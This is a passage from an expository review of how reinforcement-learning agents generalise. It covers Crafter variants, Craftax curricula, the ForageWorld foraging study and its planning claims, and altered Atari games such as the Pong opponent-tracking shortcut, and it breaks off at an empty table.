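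The hard settings also change both resources and enemies, so an agent that does badly there might be starving or losing fights. The mixed world helps a little to separate these causes, because it has the same resources as the easy ×4 world but 20 times as many zombies and 15 times as many skeletons. PPO-CNN agents trained in the default world scored 11.3 in the easy ×4 world and 11.2 in the mixed one. The difference was also under half a point for four of the other five agent types, while LSTM-CNN lost 1.2. Since many more enemies did little harm when resources were plentiful, scarcity is the likelier cause of the low scores in the hard worlds, although enemies may be much more dangerous to an agent that is already short of food.

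*Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied only the enemies, running language-model agents in Crafter with no zombies, the usual number, or twice as many. The agents learn by keeping written notes or small programs to reuse in later episodes, without updating a network. In all three settings, only one of the three learning methods beat an agent that kept no notes or programs. The other two lost their advantage as zombies became more frequent. Each agent learned in the setting where it was tested, so the experiment shows how enemies affect learning but doesn't test whether that learning transfers to other settings.

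### Changing the appearance

For the other set of tests, Stanić and colleagues drew four colour variants each of trees, cows, zombies, stone, coal and skeletons. The test worlds always contained the second, third and fourth variants in equal shares. The training worlds contained all four in varying proportions, except in the most extreme case, where they contained only the first.

The tests with changed appearances are easier to interpret than the ones with changed numbers. A recoloured cow is just as nourishing, so the test world should be about as difficult as the training world, and most of any drop in score is transfer loss. In a control where the training and test worlds used the same single variant, training and test scores differed by at most 0.2 points for all six agent types.

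| Share of each test variant in training | PPO-CNN: training score | PPO-CNN: test score | PPO-SPCNN: test score | LSTM-CNN: test score | OC-SA: test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.2 | 9.2 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 9.7 |
| 16% | 9.9 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| 8% | 9.9 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 9.2 |
| 4% | 10.1 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| 2% | 10.9 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 10.5 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.2 | 9.3 |
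| 0% | 10.5 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 8.0 |

Agents did well on the test as long as each test variant made up at least 16% of the objects in training. Below that, test scores gradually declined. PPO-CNN's training score gradually rose over the same range, so its training reward did not show the decline. The PPO-CNN agents with the highest training score, 10.9, did worse on the test than those with the lowest.

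When the agents had never seen the test variants, PPO-CNN fell from 10.5 to 7.3. The agents with memory did even worse: LSTM-CNN fell from 10.7 to 5.8 and LSTM-SPCNN from 11.9 to 6.8. In principle, a recurrent agent could try out a strange object and remember what happened. But an agent that has only ever seen one kind of cow has had no reason to learn to do that. (PPO-CNN's figures for 1% and 0% are identical down to the standard deviations, which may be a copying error, so it's unclear whether a 1% share helped it at all.)

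Even an agent that scored 7.3 may not have recognised the new objects. Stanić and colleagues think that agents in this condition relied on chance and on things that hadn't changed, such as water. According to Hafner's figures, an agent that acts at random wakes up safely in 94% of episodes and collects a sapling in half of them.

In a later experiment, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2023, *Online Prototype Alignment for Few-shot Policy Transfer*) replaced the same six kinds of object with icons from another game, NetHack. A PPO agent trained for 20 million steps earned a return of 11.62 in the original game and 3.00 with the new icons. This fall is steeper than the earlier one, but the two aren't directly comparable, because one is in return and the other in Crafter's score, and the icons look less like the originals than recoloured versions do. Both experiments show that an agent can lose much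 of its competence even when the task stays the same.

### Do object-centric agents generalise better?

Stanić and colleagues hoped agents would transfer better if they processed a scene as a collection of objects. Their OC-SA agent divides the processed image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and learns how much weight to give each patch when choosing an action. Their OC-CA agent has eight "slots", each of which can attend to different patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

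OC-CA is only loosely object-centric, because a Crafter cell is about seven pixels wide and a 16-pixel patch covers several objects. The method also benefits from all objects in Crafter being the same size. A version that had to work out which individual pixels belong together scored 6.9 in the ordinary game, against 10.0 for the version with patches.

OC-SA had the best test score in seven of the eight pairings with changed numbers. The table gives averages over all eight, recalculated from the individual results. This changes the test average for LSTM-SPCNN from the printed 9.1 to 10.2. The gaps are calculated before rounding.

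| Agent | Average training score | Average test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-CNN | 12.0 | 9.1 | 2.9 |
| PPO-SPCNN | 13.1 | 10.3 | 2.8 |
| LSTM-CNN | 13.0 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| LSTM-SPCNN | 13.5 | 10.2 | 3.3 |
| OC-SA | 14.5 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| OC-CA | 12.6 | 8.9 | 3.6 |

OC-SA's lead on the test is real but modest, and its gap is no smaller than PPO-CNN's. It seems to be a better learner in general, which raises its scores in training and test alike. OC-CA has the lowest test average and the largest gap, so attending to pieces of the image is no guarantee of anything. (These averages combine moves to harder worlds with moves to easier ones, where the gap is usually negative, so they're only useful for comparing agents.)

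With changed appearances, OC-SA's advantage was clearest when the test variants were very rare in training. When their share in training was 1%, OC-SA scored 9.3 and the best of the four ordinary agents scored 8.6. With completely new variants, OC-SA scored 8.0 and PPO-SPCNN scored 7.7, a difference well within the variation between runs. In that condition, OC-SA's score fell by 3.1 points from training to test, almost the same as PPO-CNN's fall of 3.2.

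Dividing the scene into objects doesn't solve the problem, because an agent may detect an object without knowing what it does. In an object-comparison task in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents given the true description of every object scored 0.933 with familiar shapes but only 0.213 in the hardest test with unseen ones. Object-based agents can also struggle to learn Crafter in the first place. In *Object-Category Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two of the three such agents compared soon stopped improving.

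Yi and colleagues had more success by letting the agent find out what unfamiliar objects do. Their method first detects that an object is new. A separate exploration policy then interacts with it, and a network infers from the results which familiar object it corresponds to. If hitting the new object yields wood, the agent can treat it as a tree. To train the exploration policy, they disguised familiar objects in the original game and rewarded the policy for behaviour that helped identify them.

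After four episodes of exploration in the world with NetHack icons, this agent earned a return of 10.69, which is 92% of the 11.57 it earned in the original game. The paper gives a ratio of 1.01, which doesn't match these figures. A competing method, which learned to translate new images into old ones, recovered to only 9.17 after 20 million further training steps.

The setup helped the agent, because its exploration policy trained specifically on the six kinds of object that would later change, and every new icon had an exact counterpart in the old game. The agent couldn't have used this method on an object with a new function, which an open-ended world would eventually present. It also needed several episodes in the new world, so this is fast adaptation rather than zero-shot generalisation.

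### The screen as a substitute for memory

PPO-SPCNN, an agent without memory, unlocked 19 of Crafter's 22 achievements at least occasionally within 1 million steps, and 21 within 20 million. It did so even though the game would seem to require memory, since the agent sees only a small part of the map and has to carry out long sequences of steps. Stanić and colleagues suspected that the agents were using the inventory display as a scratchpad, because an agent that can see an iron pickaxe on the screen doesn't need to remember making one.

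They therefore removed the display. PPO-CNN's score fell from 10.3 to 6.9, and LSTM-CNN's fell from 10.4 to 7.7, so the advantage from memory grew from 0.1 points to 0.8. This partly supports the scratchpad explanation, but the display also shows how hungry, thirsty and tired the agent is, so removing it takes away information about the present as well as a record of the past.

A high score in the ordinary game is therefore weak evidence that an agent can keep track of what it has done. The same agent might do much worse in a world that doesn't display this information.

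### Later results on Crafter and Craftax

Agents have become much better at the ordinary game since CrafterOOD was published in 2022. Progress has been moderate under the standard limit of 1 million steps. *CrafterDojo* (2025) lists a score of 14.5 for DreamerV3, an agent that learns a predictive model of its world. Longer training has brought agents close to solving the game. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter to run about 250 times faster on graphics processors. A PPO agent trained on this version for 1 billion steps, which took under an hour, reached 90% of the maximum reward.

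They also built a much harder game, the full Craftax, on which Simmons-Edler and colleagues later based ForageWorld. The full Craftax has nine floors of caves and dungeons, 43 actions and 65 achievements worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points, for a maximum return of 226. The points vary because agents in early experiments, which earned 1 point for every achievement, died quickly in the dungeons and learned to stay out of them.

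In Craftax too, agents' results on altered training levels can overstate how well they do on normal ones. Matthews and colleagues tried a method that creates new training levels by swapping random tiles of existing ones. Its agents found diamonds in more than 30% of episodes on the altered levels but in only 7% on normal ones, and their returns were also clearly higher on the altered levels. Of the methods compared on 20 normal test levels, this one did worst. The altered levels were probably just easier, with more resources near the start.

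Well-chosen altered worlds can also be very useful for training. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026), a language model wrote modified versions of Craftax, for example with better starting equipment or weaker enemies, and adjusted them to the agent's current abilities. The agent spent 20% of its training in the original game. After 2 billion steps, it averaged 48.55 points on 1,024 new worlds, or 21% of the maximum, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. The average fell to 42.82 when the language model could set goals but not change the worlds, and to 41.12 when it could change the worlds but had no information about the agent's progress. This fits the CrafterOOD result that training in a slightly easier world can prepare an agent for the default world better than training in the default world itself, while training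 in a much easier one usually doesn't.

In *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (October 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues did almost as well without a language model, using fixed rules to choose what the agent should practise and from which starting point. Their agents averaged 46.70, against 41.91 for PPO with the same network and number of steps. None of their agents unlocked any of the nine 8-point achievements, so the deepest floors remain unsolved.

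These results come from new maps made by the ordinary generator. They show that agents can improve at a very demanding game, but not how they would perform with a quarter of the food. In a related test, *CrafText Benchmark* (2025), where agents follow written instructions, the performance of trained agents almost halved when the instructions involved new combinations of objects.

Craftax also provides examples of differences in behaviour that average return doesn't measure. Matthews and colleagues found that their best agent became worse at defeating zombies as its return rose, because zombies live only on the surface and the agent had learned to spend its time underground, where achievements are worth more. Zhu and colleagues compared two training systems whose agents both averaged about 44 points. One system's agents defeated a gnome warrior, an enemy on the second floor below the surface,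 in 15% of episodes, while the other's did so in under 2%.

The same thing happened among three runs of a single system. Halfway through training, the run with the lowest return beat a warrior in 68% of the episodes in which it reached that floor, while the other two did so in about 1%. By the end of training, all three beat one in about three quarters of such episodes.

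## A foraging world studied with the methods of animal research

Agents with the same average return in Craftax can differ greatly in which enemies they defeat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked systematically for such differences by studying their agents much as biologists study animals. They recorded the agents' behaviour and network activity, then searched both records for patterns. They built ForageWorld for the study by changing the goal of Craftax from earning achievements to staying alive.

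### The world and its agents

Every episode starts at the centre of a newly generated arena of 96 by 96 squares. Food comes from cows, which appear at fixed places and wander outwards. Eating the cows in a patch empties it for a while, so the agent has to leave and come back later. Water comes from lakes and never runs out. Predators appear from time to time near the food and chase any agent in their line of sight. The agent also gets tired, but it can sleep only when its energy is below half, and it can't move while asleep. An episode ends when the agent's health reaches zero or after 100,000 steps, though even very good agents usually die before then.

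The standard agent is PPO with a recurrent network of 512 units, trained for 3 billion steps. Simmons-Edler and colleagues added an objective that trains the network to estimate the agent's position relative to its starting point, penalising the squared error. This imitates path integration, the ability of many animals to track their position from their own movements. In some agents they also cut about 90% of the network's connections partway through training, because connections in real brains are similarly sparse.

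### Different lives with the same return

At each step, the agent receives

reward = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

The sign is +1 if a need is above the threshold of 5 (about half its maximum), 0 if it is exactly 5, and −1 if it is below. The table shows what this means for an agent that always has the same number of needs above the threshold.

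| Needs above the threshold | Reward per step | Steps to earn a return of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.3 | about 1,667 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| 1 | −0.1 | never |
| 0 | −0.3 | never |

An agent that meets all four needs and dies after 1,000 steps therefore earns the same return as one that is always thirsty and survives for 1,667 steps, or one that is always hungry and thirsty and survives for 5,000. The first agent might forage well but be careless around predators, while the third might forage poorly but hide very well. They would probably cope very differently with twice as many predators or half as much food.

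The paper describes the reward as positive only when all four needs are above the threshold, but its formula makes the reward positive when any two are. A high return may therefore mean only that the agent lived a long time, not that it often had all its needs met. A long-lived agent can't have all four needs met throughout anyway, because its energy has to fall below half before it can sleep. Trained agents spent about 26% of their steps asleep.

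### New arenas, but not new kinds of world

Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed behaviour only in arenas that the agents had not trained in, with the network's weights frozen. These arenas had the same size and orientation as the training ones and came from the same generator with the same settings. Only the layout was new, which makes this the mildest test of generalisation.

Testing the agents in held-out arenas adds little to what the training curve shows, because each of the hundreds of thousands of training episodes already took place in a new arena. This is a strength of the design, since the agents can't have succeeded by memorising arenas. The researchers also used the held-out scores to choose which saved version of each agent to analyse, so those scores are slightly inflated.

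Simmons-Edler and colleagues varied the side of the arena (24, 48 or 96 squares) and the maximum number of cows (48, 72 or 108). They restricted agents to a forward-facing view in some variants and made predators invulnerable in other variants. They also varied the agents, by removing the memory, shrinking the network or dropping the position objective. But they trained a separate agent for each variant, and they report no test of one variant's agent in another variant's world. They wrote in an April 2026 article that their approach "generalizes across arena sizes", but this claim seems to concern their training method and analyses.

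Such tests would have needed little extra training. An agent trained with 108 cows could have played in the world with 48 cows, using the agent trained there for comparison.

### What the reward curves showed and what they missed

The reward curves did show some large effects. Agents without memory did much worse than the standard agent, and shrinking the network from 512 units to 64 also lowered performance a lot. Both results are clear without the methods of animal research, but the movement records help explain the first by showing that agents without memory often got stuck walking in small loops.

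The reward curves only partly showed another change in the agents' behaviour. Early in training, agents followed what the researchers call a "fishing" strategy, staying near the starting point for long periods. Around iteration 20,000, they abruptly began to travel farther, balance food against water better and make tools much more often. Their defence against predators then began to improve gradually.

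Each iteration collects 64 steps from 1,024 copies of the world, so iteration 20,000 comes after about 1.3 billion steps, a little under halfway through training. The researchers recorded results only every 2,048 iterations, so a change that happened "abruptly" could still have taken more than 100 million steps.

The change in behaviour may be related to pruning, because the listed settings for the standard agent remove most of the network's connections at the same point, iteration 20,000. The researchers report that pruning left behaviour largely unchanged, which counts against this explanation. They also say they chose a point at which the agent was already beginning to perform reasonably well, so the timing may reflect that choice. Plotting the same measures for an agent with all its connections would settle whether pruning contributed to the change.

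Without the position objective, agents did worse in large arenas but just as well in small ones, so anyone who looked only at the reward curves from small arenas would have concluded that the objective was useless. The likely reason for the difference is that an agent in a small arena is never far from food, while in a large one it has to find its way back across a long stretch of ground that it can't see. The curves for large arenas show the drop in performance but not its cause, which became clearer when the researchers looked inside the network.

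The full paper reports that removing the objective had little effect on how agents moved. But *ForageWorld*, a conference abstract from the same project (Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2025), reports that agents trained with the objective explored more of the arena and took uncertainty about their position into account. The results may differ because they describe different versions of the agents or use different measures of exploration.

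Agents with a forward-facing view learned faster at first than agents that could see all around them, and ended with similar performance. But they began long-range exploration earlier in training and often searched small areas more densely. The paper says the similar final performance conceals major differences in behaviour. However, its detailed data on these agents' behaviour cover only the early and middle parts of training, so the two groups may have behaved more alike by the end.

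Less surprisingly, agents trained with invulnerable predators moved similarly to standard agents, which could hurt predators, and survived about as long. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that the standard agents mainly avoid predators instead of fighting them. This doesn't quite follow, because agents that have never been able to fight will learn to escape, whatever the standard agents do. A better test would have been to train a standard agent and then make the predators invulnerable. If the agent relied on fighting, its survival time would drop.

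### Dividing a path into kinds of movement

Over a whole episode, an agent's path looks like a tangle of lines. The researchers used three methods to find order in it.

In a new arena, agents first made loops that started and ended near the centre, each in a new direction and reaching farther than the last. Once they had covered much of the arena, they mostly travelled directly between food patches they had already found, with some further exploration along the way. Ants that have lost their nest and bees on their first flights make similar loops. This comparison is interesting but only suggestive, because it was made by eye from a few example paths viewed in sequence.

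The position objective may also help explain the loops. It rewards the network for tracking the agent's position relative to the centre, and the researchers think agents may return there to reorient themselves, though an animal's nest matters to it for many other reasons.

The next method, path segmentation, divides a path into kinds of movement without telling the program what kinds to look for. It works as follows:

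1. At each moment, measure how far the agent moves and how sharply it turns, using a window of seven steps.
2. Group the moments with similar measurements. In ForageWorld this produced three groups, which correspond to short-range, mid-range and long-range movement.
3. Fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to find which features of the situation best predict a switch from one group to another.

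The useful predictors included how hungry the agent was, whether a predator was near, how many cows were nearby and how uncertain the agent was about its position. Mid-range movement often coincided with predators, and short-range movement with eating. The link with eating is almost automatic, because an agent has to stay close to a cow to eat it. The link with predators is more informative because it suggests that agents move in a particular way in response to danger, though predators could also tend to turn up where agents already move that way.

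Occupancy entropy condenses a path into a single number for how widely the agent spread its time. If the agent spends a share pᵢ of its time in square i, the standard formula is

H = −sum of pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ)

An agent that never moves has an entropy of 0. The entropy is 1 if the agent divides its time equally between two squares, and 2 if it divides its time equally between four. The maximum in ForageWorld is about 13.2, for an agent that spends the same time in each of the 9,216 squares. Entropy makes it easy to see when agents stop "fishing" and start to explore. But it doesn't depend on the order of visits, so an agent that wanders at random can have the same entropy as one that searches methodically. Agents that live longer also have time to visit more squares, so a rise in entropy may partly reflect better survival.

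### Which patch does an agent return to?

To find out what agents look for in a patch, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a regression to 7,978 observations from five agents. They took each occasion on which an agent ate at a patch it had visited before, went back 50 steps and treated that moment as the decision. The regression then predicts whether a given patch was the chosen one from the agent's history with it:

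ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇x₇

Here p is the probability that the agent chose the patch, a is a constant that can differ between agents, and the seven x's describe the agent's past experience of the patch. A positive coefficient b means agents favour patches with more of the corresponding feature. The standard errors suggest that the variables share a common scale, so the last column gives the change in the odds for an increase of about one standard deviation.

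| History of the patch | Coefficient | Change in the odds of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | about −0.6 | −45% |
| Number of cows seen there | 0.53 | +70% |
| Error in the agent's estimate of its position there | 0.09 | +10% |
| Encounters with predators there | −0.09 | −9% |
| How often the agent ate there | −0.08 | −8% |
| Length of past stays | −0.06 | −6% |
| How often the agent drank there | 0.01 | no clear effect |

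The agents tended to return to patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows. The other effects are small but still interesting, because avoiding a patch where predators have appeared requires some memory of those encounters. However, the regression treats all observations as independent, although they come from just five agents and many come from the same episodes. This makes the small effects look more certain than they are.

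The paper interprets the coefficient for past stays as a mild preference for patches where the agent stayed longer. But the coefficient is negative, which means the opposite unless higher values of the variable stand for shorter stays. The negative coefficient for recency fits the paper's interpretation if the variable measures the time since the last visit.

All seven variables together explain only a small part of the agents' choices. The regression's pseudo-R², a rough counterpart of the share of variance explained, is 0.12. This is about 16% of the highest possible value, which is 0.75 because there are about as many chosen as unchosen patches. The agents might still choose systematically, by weighing things that the regression leaves out or combining the variables in ways that it can't represent.

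The most important omission from the published regression is distance, which both the paper and the earlier abstract name among the factors that guide the agents' choices. A patch that the agent left recently is usually close by, so the strong effect of recency might be an effect of distance. The definition of a choice is also a problem, because an occasion counts only if the agent ate, and an agent passing through several patches is more likely to eat where there are more cows. An agent that wandered and ate whatever it came across might therefore produce the two largest coefficients without choosing between patches. Running the same regression on such an agent would show how much of the pattern can arise without memory.

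The agents' movements are further evidence that they use memory, besides the failure of agents without it. Badman and colleagues report that agents travelled directly to known patches outside their field of view, including some they had not seen for hundreds of steps.

### Reading positions from the network

The researchers' main evidence for planning comes from decoding, which means predicting something about the agent from the internal state of its network. At each step, the state of the recurrent network is a list of 512 numbers, h. For each time gap, such as 50 steps ahead, they fitted a linear formula

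predicted position = A × h + b

where A is a table of 2 by 512 weights and b is a pair of constants. One row of A gives the east-west position and the other the north-south position. The fitting method, ridge regression, penalises large weights, so the formula relies less on accidental patterns. They fitted the formula on the first 75% of each episode and tested it on the last 25%. Then they compared its error with a baseline derived from how far the agent typically moves in the time available.

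The formula predicted positions better than the baseline for up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. It worked for positions relative to the starting point, but did no better than chance for positions relative to the agent's own body. The predictions improved over the course of training, and one formula worked for the same agent in many different arenas. The researchers note that the arenas all share the same size and orientation, which probably explains why one formula was enough. The networks with few connections gave somewhat better predictions than the full ones.

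When the researchers removed the position objective, the predictions fell to chance. The pressure to survive was not enough to produce the map-like code, at least not in a form that a linear formula could decode. The researchers had trained the network to know its position but not to predict future positions, which they consider the most striking part of the result.

### Is this planning?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue from several findings that the agents plan. The agents explore a new arena in an orderly way, then return to patches that fit a set of sensible preferences. The researchers can also decode from an agent's network where it will be 50 to 100 steps later, and the decoding becomes more accurate with training, although the training objective doesn't require a plan or a model of the world. They accept that behaviour alone can't show whether an agent is planning, because an agent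 walking towards food might be following a planned route, deciding afresh at every step or obeying a simple rule. They therefore rely heavily on the decoding. They also suggest that planning may be a matter of degree.

An agent's future position can be predictable even if the agent hasn't planned it. If an agent has been walking east for some time and tends to keep going, its current position and direction are enough to predict roughly where it will soon be. A network that stores both will pass the decoding test even if it chooses every action without planning ahead.

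Position alone may be enough to beat the baseline. Suppose that the baseline amounts to guessing that the agent will stay where it is. An agent near the eastern edge of the arena can't go much farther east, so on average it will move back towards the middle. As a simplified example, let σ be the typical distance of the agent from the centre along one axis, and let the correlation between its position now and 50 steps later be 0.5. Guessing that it stays put gives a typical error of

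σ × √(2 × (1 − 0.5)) = σ

Guessing that it will be half as far from the centre gives

σ × √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87σ

The second guess is 13% better, though it uses only the current position. The position objective trains the network to store the current position, which would also explain why future positions become much harder to decode without that objective. The decoder would support a claim of planning only if it predicted future positions better than a formula given the agent's current position, its recent movements and what it can see.

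The claims about how far ahead the agents plan also go beyond the evidence. The decoding supports a limit of 50 to 100 steps, whereas the April 2026 article describes agents as planning their visits up to hundreds of steps ahead. Training gives them little reason to plan beyond 100 steps, because it discounts future rewards by 1% per step. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 300 steps away counts for 5%.

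It is still plausible that a model-free agent can plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports much stronger evidence of planning by such an agent in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The paper defines an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

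Their agent's recurrent network keeps a separate set of internal values for each square of the grid and processes every observation three times before the agent moves. They trained linear decoders to predict, from these values, the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. These decoders did far better than others that received only the picture of the puzzle, which were trained to check how much could be predicted without the network.

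The decoded plans improved when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if it used the time to search. In some examples it seemed to try a short route, find it blocked and switch to a longer one. It also formed plans in puzzles unlike those it had trained on, such as ones with extra boxes or with walls that appeared partway through.

Most importantly, the researchers tested whether changing the agent's plans changed its behaviour. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They then altered the agent's internal values to represent the short route as one it would never take and the first square of the long route as its next move. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer of the network they altered, compared with 28% to 34% after random changes of the same size. Altering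 the planned route of a box instead worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues report no experiment of this kind. A similar experiment in ForageWorld could alter the network's stored position and check whether the agent then sets off in the wrong direction. If it did, that would show that the agent uses the stored position to navigate, but not that it compares possible routes. So far, the evidence for memory and a sense of position is much better than the evidence for planning. Bush and colleagues also leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan, and ForageWorld is closer to that case than Sokoban is.

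### Does good foraging need a world model?

Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) argue in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents forage well because they can predict what will happen. They used a much simpler task than ForageWorld, with two food patches and no predators. The reward per step falls the longer the agent stays in a patch, and is 30 × e^(−0.01n) on its nth step there. The agent has to decide when to leave a patch and walk to the other.

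This task has a known best solution, which ForageWorld lacks. Biologists call it the marginal value theorem. A forager should leave a patch when its current yield drops to the average yield of the whole environment, including the time it spends travelling. If all patches are alike and travel takes x steps, the best length of stay is the n that maximises

[r(1) + r(2) + … + r(n)] / (x + n)

where r(n) is the reward on the nth step. For patches 3 squares apart, this gives about 24 steps. For patches 9 squares apart it gives about 40, because a longer journey makes it worth staying longer.

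They compared three agents on four maps, with patches 3, 5, 7 and 9 squares apart. DreamerV2 learns a model of the world and trains its policy on imagined experience, while PPO and R2D2 are model-free. Each trained for 1.5 million steps, with three runs per agent. R2D2 learned nothing useful. DreamerV2 stayed in patches for roughly the best length of time and walked almost directly between them. PPO stayed much too long, especially on the map where patches were closest together, and wandered between them. The paper attributes the agents' ability to adapt "entirely to the concept of a world model".

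That conclusion is too strong. The researchers didn't tune any of the agents, and 1.5 million steps is very little training for PPO. They also calculated the best length of stay assuming that the agent walks straight to the other patch. By the same formula, an agent that wanders for 50 steps on the way should stay in each patch for about 86 steps. Some of PPO's extra time in each patch may therefore be a sensible response to its poor navigation.

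DreamerV2's settings include a tanh transformation, which squeezes all large rewards to almost exactly 1. If the researchers applied it directly to rewards that start near 30, a patch would seem equally good to the agent for the first 200 steps. It would be hard to explain why the agent learned to leave after about 24 to 40 steps, unless it was responding to something other than the falling reward.

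Earlier work also shows that a model-free agent can do well at this kind of task, as in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022). Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues trained model-free agents with recurrent networks in a 3D world with two patches, whose rewards declined at the same rate. Training lasted 120 million steps, 80 times as long as in the later study. The patches were between 5 and 12 metres apart in each training episode, and 6, 8, 10 or 12 metres apart in the tests. The agents stayed in a patch about 10 steps longer for every extra metre between patches, so they adjusted to each world without any change to their weights.

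On average, the twelve agents stayed 15.8 steps longer than is optimal under the theorem. In the theorem, a reward is worth the same whenever it arrives, but training discounts later rewards. A discounting agent should be more reluctant to leave, because it gives up a certain reward now for a better one after a journey. When Wispinski and colleagues included discounting in the calculation, the agents stayed only 0.9 steps too long, a difference well within the margin of error. They also judged each agent against the average reward it earned, which accounts for slow or indirect travel.

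Discounting may therefore also partly explain PPO's long stays in the later study, although Fonseca and colleagues don't give PPO's discount rate. DreamerV2 also discounted future rewards, by 0.5% per step, and tended to stay slightly too long on three of the four maps.

Wispinski and colleagues also found that activity in some units of the agents' networks rose while an agent was in a patch, and rose faster before early departures than before late ones. Neurons in foraging monkeys show a similar pattern. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove that the agents decide in the same way as monkeys, or that the rising activity causes the agents to leave.

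A world model may well help an agent learn to forage from less experience, since DreamerV2 came close to the best solution after only 1.5 million steps, but agents can forage well without one. The studies don't show which type of agent would cope better with a new kind of world, because Fonseca and colleagues tested their agents on the four training maps, and Wispinski and colleagues tested theirs within the range of distances used in training.

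## Atari games made easier or noisier

Several groups have used altered versions of Atari console games to run the kind of test missing from the foraging studies. These games are not open-ended, since each one is small, has a single score to maximise and soon runs out of new situations. They are useful here because an experimenter can stop the traffic in one game or repaint the player in another without changing anything else, which makes it clear what caused a drop in score.

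The games' source code isn't public, so their rules are hard to edit. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, some memory cells hold the cars' colours and others control their movement. Writing zeros into the colour cells turns every car black.

### Why test on an easier game?

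When an agent does worse in a harder world, as in Crafter with scarce food and many zombies, the drop mixes the added difficulty with poor transfer. An easier test world avoids this problem. Suppose the best attainable score in the altered game is at least as high as in the original. The agent's original score can't exceed the best attainable one, so

best attainable score in the easier game − agent's score there ≥ agent's original score − agent's score in the easier game

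The right-hand side is the drop, so the whole drop is due to poor transfer, and the true loss may be larger. This works even without a reference agent.

The altered game has to be easier to score in, and removing dangers doesn't guarantee that. If a player earns points by shooting enemies, a game without enemies is safer but may offer fewer points. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore recruited people to play the original and altered versions. They count a change as a simplification if human scores do not drop.

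A drop in performance on an easier game still doesn't prove that the agent uses a shortcut, a particular cue that works in training but isn't what the task is meant to require. The network might instead behave erratically because the screen looks unfamiliar. Blüml and colleagues tend to treat the two as the same. Showing that an agent uses a shortcut requires a guess about the cue and a test that removes it, and the best example of this is Pong.

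### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the final score ranges from −21 for losing every point to 21 for winning every point. The built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are therefore more than 99% correlated, so an agent can tell roughly where the ball is by looking at the opponent.

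Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered the problem by using agents called SCoBots, whose decisions a person can read. A SCoBot takes a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distance, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers suggest that the opponent's paddle is the more reliable cue because the ball flickers.

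Ordinary deep networks have no such tree to read, so the researchers altered the game instead. When they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both SCoBots and PPO agents fell to about the level of random play. Performance dropped similarly for agents trained with DQN, an older algorithm that estimates the value of each action.

In another version, called "lazy enemy", the opponent hits the ball and then stands still until the agent returns it. An agent that tracks the ball should be unaffected, but one that copies the opponent's height will wait in the wrong place. The PPO agents tested by Blüml and colleagues averaged 18 in ordinary Pong and −15 against the lazy enemy. A reward curve that levels off near the maximum would not have revealed this weakness.

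The ball alone gives an agent enough information to play well. SCoBots trained without the opponent in their list of objects could play both ordinary Pong and the version with an invisible opponent. In the first HackAtari experiments, Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO directly against the lazy enemy. It scored 18.1 against that opponent, while PPO trained in the ordinary game scored −12.6 against it. The transfer loss is therefore 30.7 points on a scale that spans 42.

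Importance maps, a common tool for inspecting networks, failed to reveal the shortcut. They highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice, but don't show what the network uses each part for. In Pong they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a good player would also watch.

The evidence that deep networks follow the opponent is still indirect. The lazy enemy creates combinations of ball and paddle positions that hardly ever occur in training, and a network could fail on these without copying the paddle. A more direct test would place the opponent's paddle at various heights and check whether the agent moves to match. Not every agent seems to depend on this shortcut. The score of agents trained with IMPALA, a method that gathers experience from many copies of the game at once, fell only from 9 to 6 against the lazy enemy.

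### Seventeen games and 128 people

Blüml and colleagues extended the test to 17 games with one to four changes each, for a total of 30 or 32 variations (the paper gives both numbers). They compared six kinds of agent that learn from pixels and several that receive information about objects. Most had trained on the original game for 200 million frames, though some of the object-based agents had trained for only 40 million. The researchers then tested the agents without further training, using three random seeds and 30 episodes per game version.

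For comparison, 128 people recruited online each played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one altered version for 15 minutes each. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
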